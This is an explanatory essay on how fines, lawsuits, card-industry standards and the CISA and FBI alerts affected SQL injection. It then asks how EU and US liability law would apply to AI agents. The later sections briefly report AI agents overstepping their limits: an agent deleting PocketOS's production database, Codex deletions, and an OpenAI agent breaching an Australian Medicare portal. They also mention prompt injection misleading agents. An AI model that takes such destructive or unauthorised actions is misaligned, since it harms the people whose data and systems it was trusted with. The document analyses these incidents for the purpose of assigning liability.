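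## Did liability and regulation reduce SQL injection, and would they work for agents?

Fines and lawsuits can change a company's decision about whether a known flaw is worth paying to fix. US regulators were pursuing companies over SQL injection by 2003, early enough to have contributed to its decline. But most penalties were small, and most fell on breached companies, which had not always written the faulty code.

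### Guess and Petco

In February 2002, programmer Jeremiah Jacks found an SQL injection flaw in the website of Guess, a clothing company. By his count, the flaw exposed more than 200,000 card numbers, according to a story archived by the Information Security News mailing list. Guess had promised customers that it stored such data in an unreadable, encrypted form.

That promise gave the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a case, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers. In its formal complaint, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), the FTC also argued that Guess should have known better. Experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997, a security organisation had offered free defences in 1998, and reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000.

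Guess settled in June 2003 without a fine. The FTC required the company to set up a security programme and have an independent professional certify the programme within a year and every two years after that. Each violation of the order could cost Guess up to $11,000. The agency also referred businesses to OWASP's list of serious web flaws, so the case helped publicise the problem.

Jacks found a similar flaw at Petco, a pet supplies retailer, which settled with the FTC on much the same terms in November 2004. This was the FTC's fifth case over false security promises, and Jacks, a volunteer, had prompted two of the five.

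The FTC then acted against other retailers. eWeek's *FTC Wags Finger at Retail Site for Weak Data Security* reports that Life Is Good, another clothing company, had to pay for an audit every other year for 20 years. The FTC faulted it for lacking "simple, free or low-cost" defences. eWeek's *Geeks.com Settles FTC Charges* reports that the computer retailer Geeks.com had to undergo audits for ten years.

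### Card companies and TalkTalk

Card companies could impose much larger costs, because retailers and payment processors can't do business without them. In December 2004, they adopted a common security standard, PCI DSS, which binds these businesses by contract. It covered SQL injection from the start.

One early test was CardSystems, a card processor that attackers had breached through SQL injection a few months before. *CardSystems Solutions Settles FTC Charges* (2006) describes the loss of tens of millions of card numbers and millions of dollars in fraudulent purchases. The FTC again required a security programme, but Visa and American Express had already decided to stop working with the company, a far heavier penalty for a card processor.

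Heartland, another processor, lost even more. In August 2009, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies in attacks that began with SQL injection. Heartland agreed in January 2010 to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. An assessor had certified Heartland under PCI DSS in April 2008, a few months after the attackers got in. The standard made breaches more expensive, but certification didn't show that a company's code was safe.

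The best-known British case came later, in October 2015, when attackers used SQL injection on three web pages that the telecoms company TalkTalk had acquired in 2009 with another company's UK business. They accessed the personal details of 156,959 customers, including 15,656 bank account numbers, according to *TalkTalk cyber attack* by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. Attackers had used SQL injection on TalkTalk twice that summer, but nobody was monitoring the pages. The database software also had a bug whose fix had been available for more than three and a half years.

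The ICO fined TalkTalk £400,000 in 2016, its largest fine at the time, but accepted £320,000 because TalkTalk paid early, or about £2 per affected customer. The attack cost TalkTalk around £42 million and it lost 101,000 subscribers, according to IBTimes UK, while The Open University cites £60 million and 95,000 customers. Even the lower cost estimate is about 130 times what TalkTalk paid the ICO, so other companies had more reason to fear losing customers than to fear the regulator.

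### MOVEit

Guess and TalkTalk could change the code on their own websites, but customers of MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program, depended on its maker, Progress Software, to change the program's code.

In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit's web interface, CVE-2023-34362. The attackers didn't need an account. They used the flaw to get into the database, then installed a small program on the server that let them download files. Progress, which makes MOVEit, learned of the attack on the evening of 28 May. It released patches for three critical flaws between 31 May and 15 June, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

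By March 2024, the security company Emsisoft had counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. Some of the organisations had never bought MOVEit. The BBC, for example, lost staff data because its payroll provider used the program.

A federal court in Massachusetts is handling the US lawsuits together. In its financial report for the quarter to 31 May 2026, Progress Software (2026) wrote that the court had dismissed 23 of the 33 claims in the test complaint, in whole or in part. The court had ordered both sides to finish gathering facts by 29 September, and had scheduled arguments on whether the victims can sue as a class to run into the last quarter of the year. Progress did not expect the litigation to end within twelve months. Several government investigations had closed without enforcement action.

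Three years after the attack, the direct cost to Progress was still small:

| Progress's spending, March–May 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| MOVEit vulnerability, after insurance payments | $1.3 million |
| Product development | $48.8 million |
| Sales and marketing | $54.3 million |

The company could still lose in court. An insurer that covered a victim's expenses is also suing to recover them, so the software's maker could eventually have to pay some of the cost.

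Meanwhile, organisations that used MOVEit, or whose suppliers did, have been paying. Law360's *IN RE* reports that Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $13 each before legal fees. A Nebraska bank had agreed the month before to pay $2.4 million. In *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents victims, quotes the court's finding that direct users had plausibly failed to take reasonable care of the data. These users couldn't have parameterized Progress's query, though they could have taken other precautions, such as deleting old files from the server.

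### The CISA and FBI alerts

MOVEit also prompted the US government to address software makers directly. CISA (2024) announced a joint alert with the FBI on 25 March 2024. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024) urged senior executives to order a formal review of their companies' code. If the review found SQL injection, the alert said, developers should eliminate the whole class of flaw from current and future products. It also said customers should ask their suppliers whether they had done this review.

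The agencies noted that MySQL had offered prepared statements since 2004. They called input sanitization brittle and hard to enforce at scale. Instead, they recommended libraries that make the safe method the default, with automatic checks before developers merge new code. Google had already done something similar.

CISA and the FBI issued a second alert, the *Secure by Design Alert*, on 10 July 2024, after attackers used OS command injection against network equipment. It recommends using library functions, such as Python's `os.mkdir()` for creating a folder, or an argument array where no such function exists.

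The agencies suggested rules that reject `os.system`, `shell=True` and any command supplied as a single string. These rules would rightly reject many MCP handlers, but they would also reject an agent's shell tool, whose purpose is to run command strings.

Neither alert has legal force, and executives who ignore them face no penalty. In the year after June 2024, SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000, and the number of exploited OS command injection flaws in MITRE's data more than tripled between the 2024 and 2025 editions, to 20. These counts give no sign that the alerts worked, but they don't prove that the alerts failed, because both depend heavily on what people report and products take years to change.

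### Did the penalties come at the right time?

| Year | Case | Who bore the cost | Direct penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Guess | Website operator | Regular audits, no fine |
| 2004 | Petco | Website operator | Regular audits, no fine |
| 2010 | Heartland and Visa | Payment processor | Up to $60 million |
| 2016 | TalkTalk | Website operator | £320,000 |
| 2026 | Bank of America and EY | MOVEit users and their suppliers | $2.5 million |
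| Undecided | Progress Software | Software maker | – |

The early FTC cases and the card standard came just before SQL injection reports peaked in 2008, so they could have contributed to the decline that followed. TalkTalk's fine came twelve years after MySQL introduced prepared statements, and MOVEit came even later. Neither can explain the decline, which had already happened, but both may have pushed owners of old code to repair it.

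Liability could also explain why well-known applications improved faster on SQL injection than on cross-site scripting before 2010. SQL injection can expose a whole table of card numbers, which were what regulators and card companies cared about. But Scholte and colleagues' data included free programs such as WordPress and Joomla, whose volunteers had little to fear from the FTC, and the card standard covered both flaws.

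None of the SQL injection studies described so far isolates an effect of liability. To do that, a researcher would need to compare the number of flaws in the code of similar companies that faced different penalties. Public records rarely contain those counts.

US states adopted laws in different years that require companies to tell people about data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. This suggests that legal pressure can have a modest effect. It doesn't show whether companies wrote safer queries, since consumers who receive a warning can also protect themselves.

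### The EU's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will shift more of the cost to software makers. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability. So if an agent's design were defective because it allowed prompt injection to cause serious harm, its maker couldn't escape liability by blaming the attacker.

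Only individuals can claim, however, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destroyed personal data |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
| An agent e-mails a supplier's confidential price to a competitor | No |
| Attackers copy personal data through SQL injection | No, a leak alone doesn't count |

Even the family might receive little if the photographs had mainly sentimental value, because national law determines compensation for non-material loss. The directive would have done little for MOVEit's victims, and it leaves most business losses to contracts and other law.

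The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, instead sets requirements that makers must meet before anyone suffers harm. Under the timetable in the adopted text, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements apply, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Fines for breaking the central requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

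These rules would apply to a commercial harness that users install, but not to a tool that a volunteer gives away outside any business, as many MCP servers probably are. A company that builds a free tool into its own product is still responsible for that product under both laws. That gives harness makers a reason to check the handlers they include, though not those their users add later.

It is less clear how the Cyber Resilience Act would treat prompt injection, which is well known and exploitable but has no complete fix. If regulators count it as a known exploitable vulnerability, makers could probably comply only by limiting what a misled agent can do, such as by giving it narrow tools and running it in a sandbox.

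### US law and the Medicare portal

In the US, claims over harmful software depend mostly on state contract and negligence law. Licences usually limit what customers can recover, and negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed in a case about a teenager's death.

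California has removed one possible defence for agents. Under a state law known as AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide which defendant was at fault. An agent's command can involve at least four:

| Party | What it controls | A possible failing |
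|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training and testing | Releasing a model that often confuses file paths |
| Harness maker | Tools, sandbox and default permissions | Offering an unconfined shell by default |
| Tool author | The handler | Joining a path into a shell command |
| Deployer | Credentials, data and settings | Giving the agent access to a live database it doesn't need |

The deletion of PocketOS's database involved all four: Anthropic's model, Cursor's harness, Railway's deletion call and the token in PocketOS's files. Each company could point to something another might have done to prevent it. A user who had switched off a sandbox, as many of those affected by the Codex deletions had, might also recover less in damages.

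In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That is the handler's author when a handler is faulty, and usually the harness maker when a sandbox is missing, because one change to the defaults protects every user. When a token is too powerful, it may be the deployer or the service that issued the token. Holding only the deployer liable would repeat the problem with the MOVEit settlements, in which the organisations that paid could not fix the code.

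An incident in Australia shows why governments may want more than compensation. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the effects were minor, damages would be too small to put much pressure on the company, but a duty to report quickly doesn't depend on the size of the loss. TalkTalk told the regulator about its breach within a day of discovering it.

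### When a cheap alternative makes the shell negligent

Someone who claims negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

```
B < P × L
```

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. A known, cheap fix makes B small, and public warnings make it hard for a defendant to claim that P seemed low. The FTC made both points against Guess, although its case rested on deception rather than negligence.

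Repairing a handler that joins a path into a shell command might cost about $63 in model usage, based on the rough estimate from Sumner's port of Bun. If the flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $100. That is more than the repair cost, so leaving the flaw in place would be negligent even on these modest assumptions. A claimant could also cite CISA and the FBI, which have named the unsafe calls and the replacement, as evidence that the fix was well known.

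The handler's developer couldn't defend it by showing that other developers wrote theirs the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner had not supplied working radios, so the crews missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court found the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

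It would be harder to argue that offering a shell at all is negligent. For a general-purpose agent, the burden of removing the shell (B) includes all the work the agent could no longer do. For many design claims, US product liability law similarly requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A lab could answer that nobody has yet built a set of typed tools that does the same job as a shell.

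That answer is weaker for an agent with a limited job, such as handling refunds, or for one that works on a single business platform, where Bechard and colleagues' `api_call` tool did as well as a terminal.

A claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented the harm. Structured tools would have prevented it if a shell had misread a path, but not in a case like PocketOS's. The claimant there would have a stronger argument that a narrower token or an undo period would have prevented the harm. Railway already offered both in some form when the agent deleted the database.
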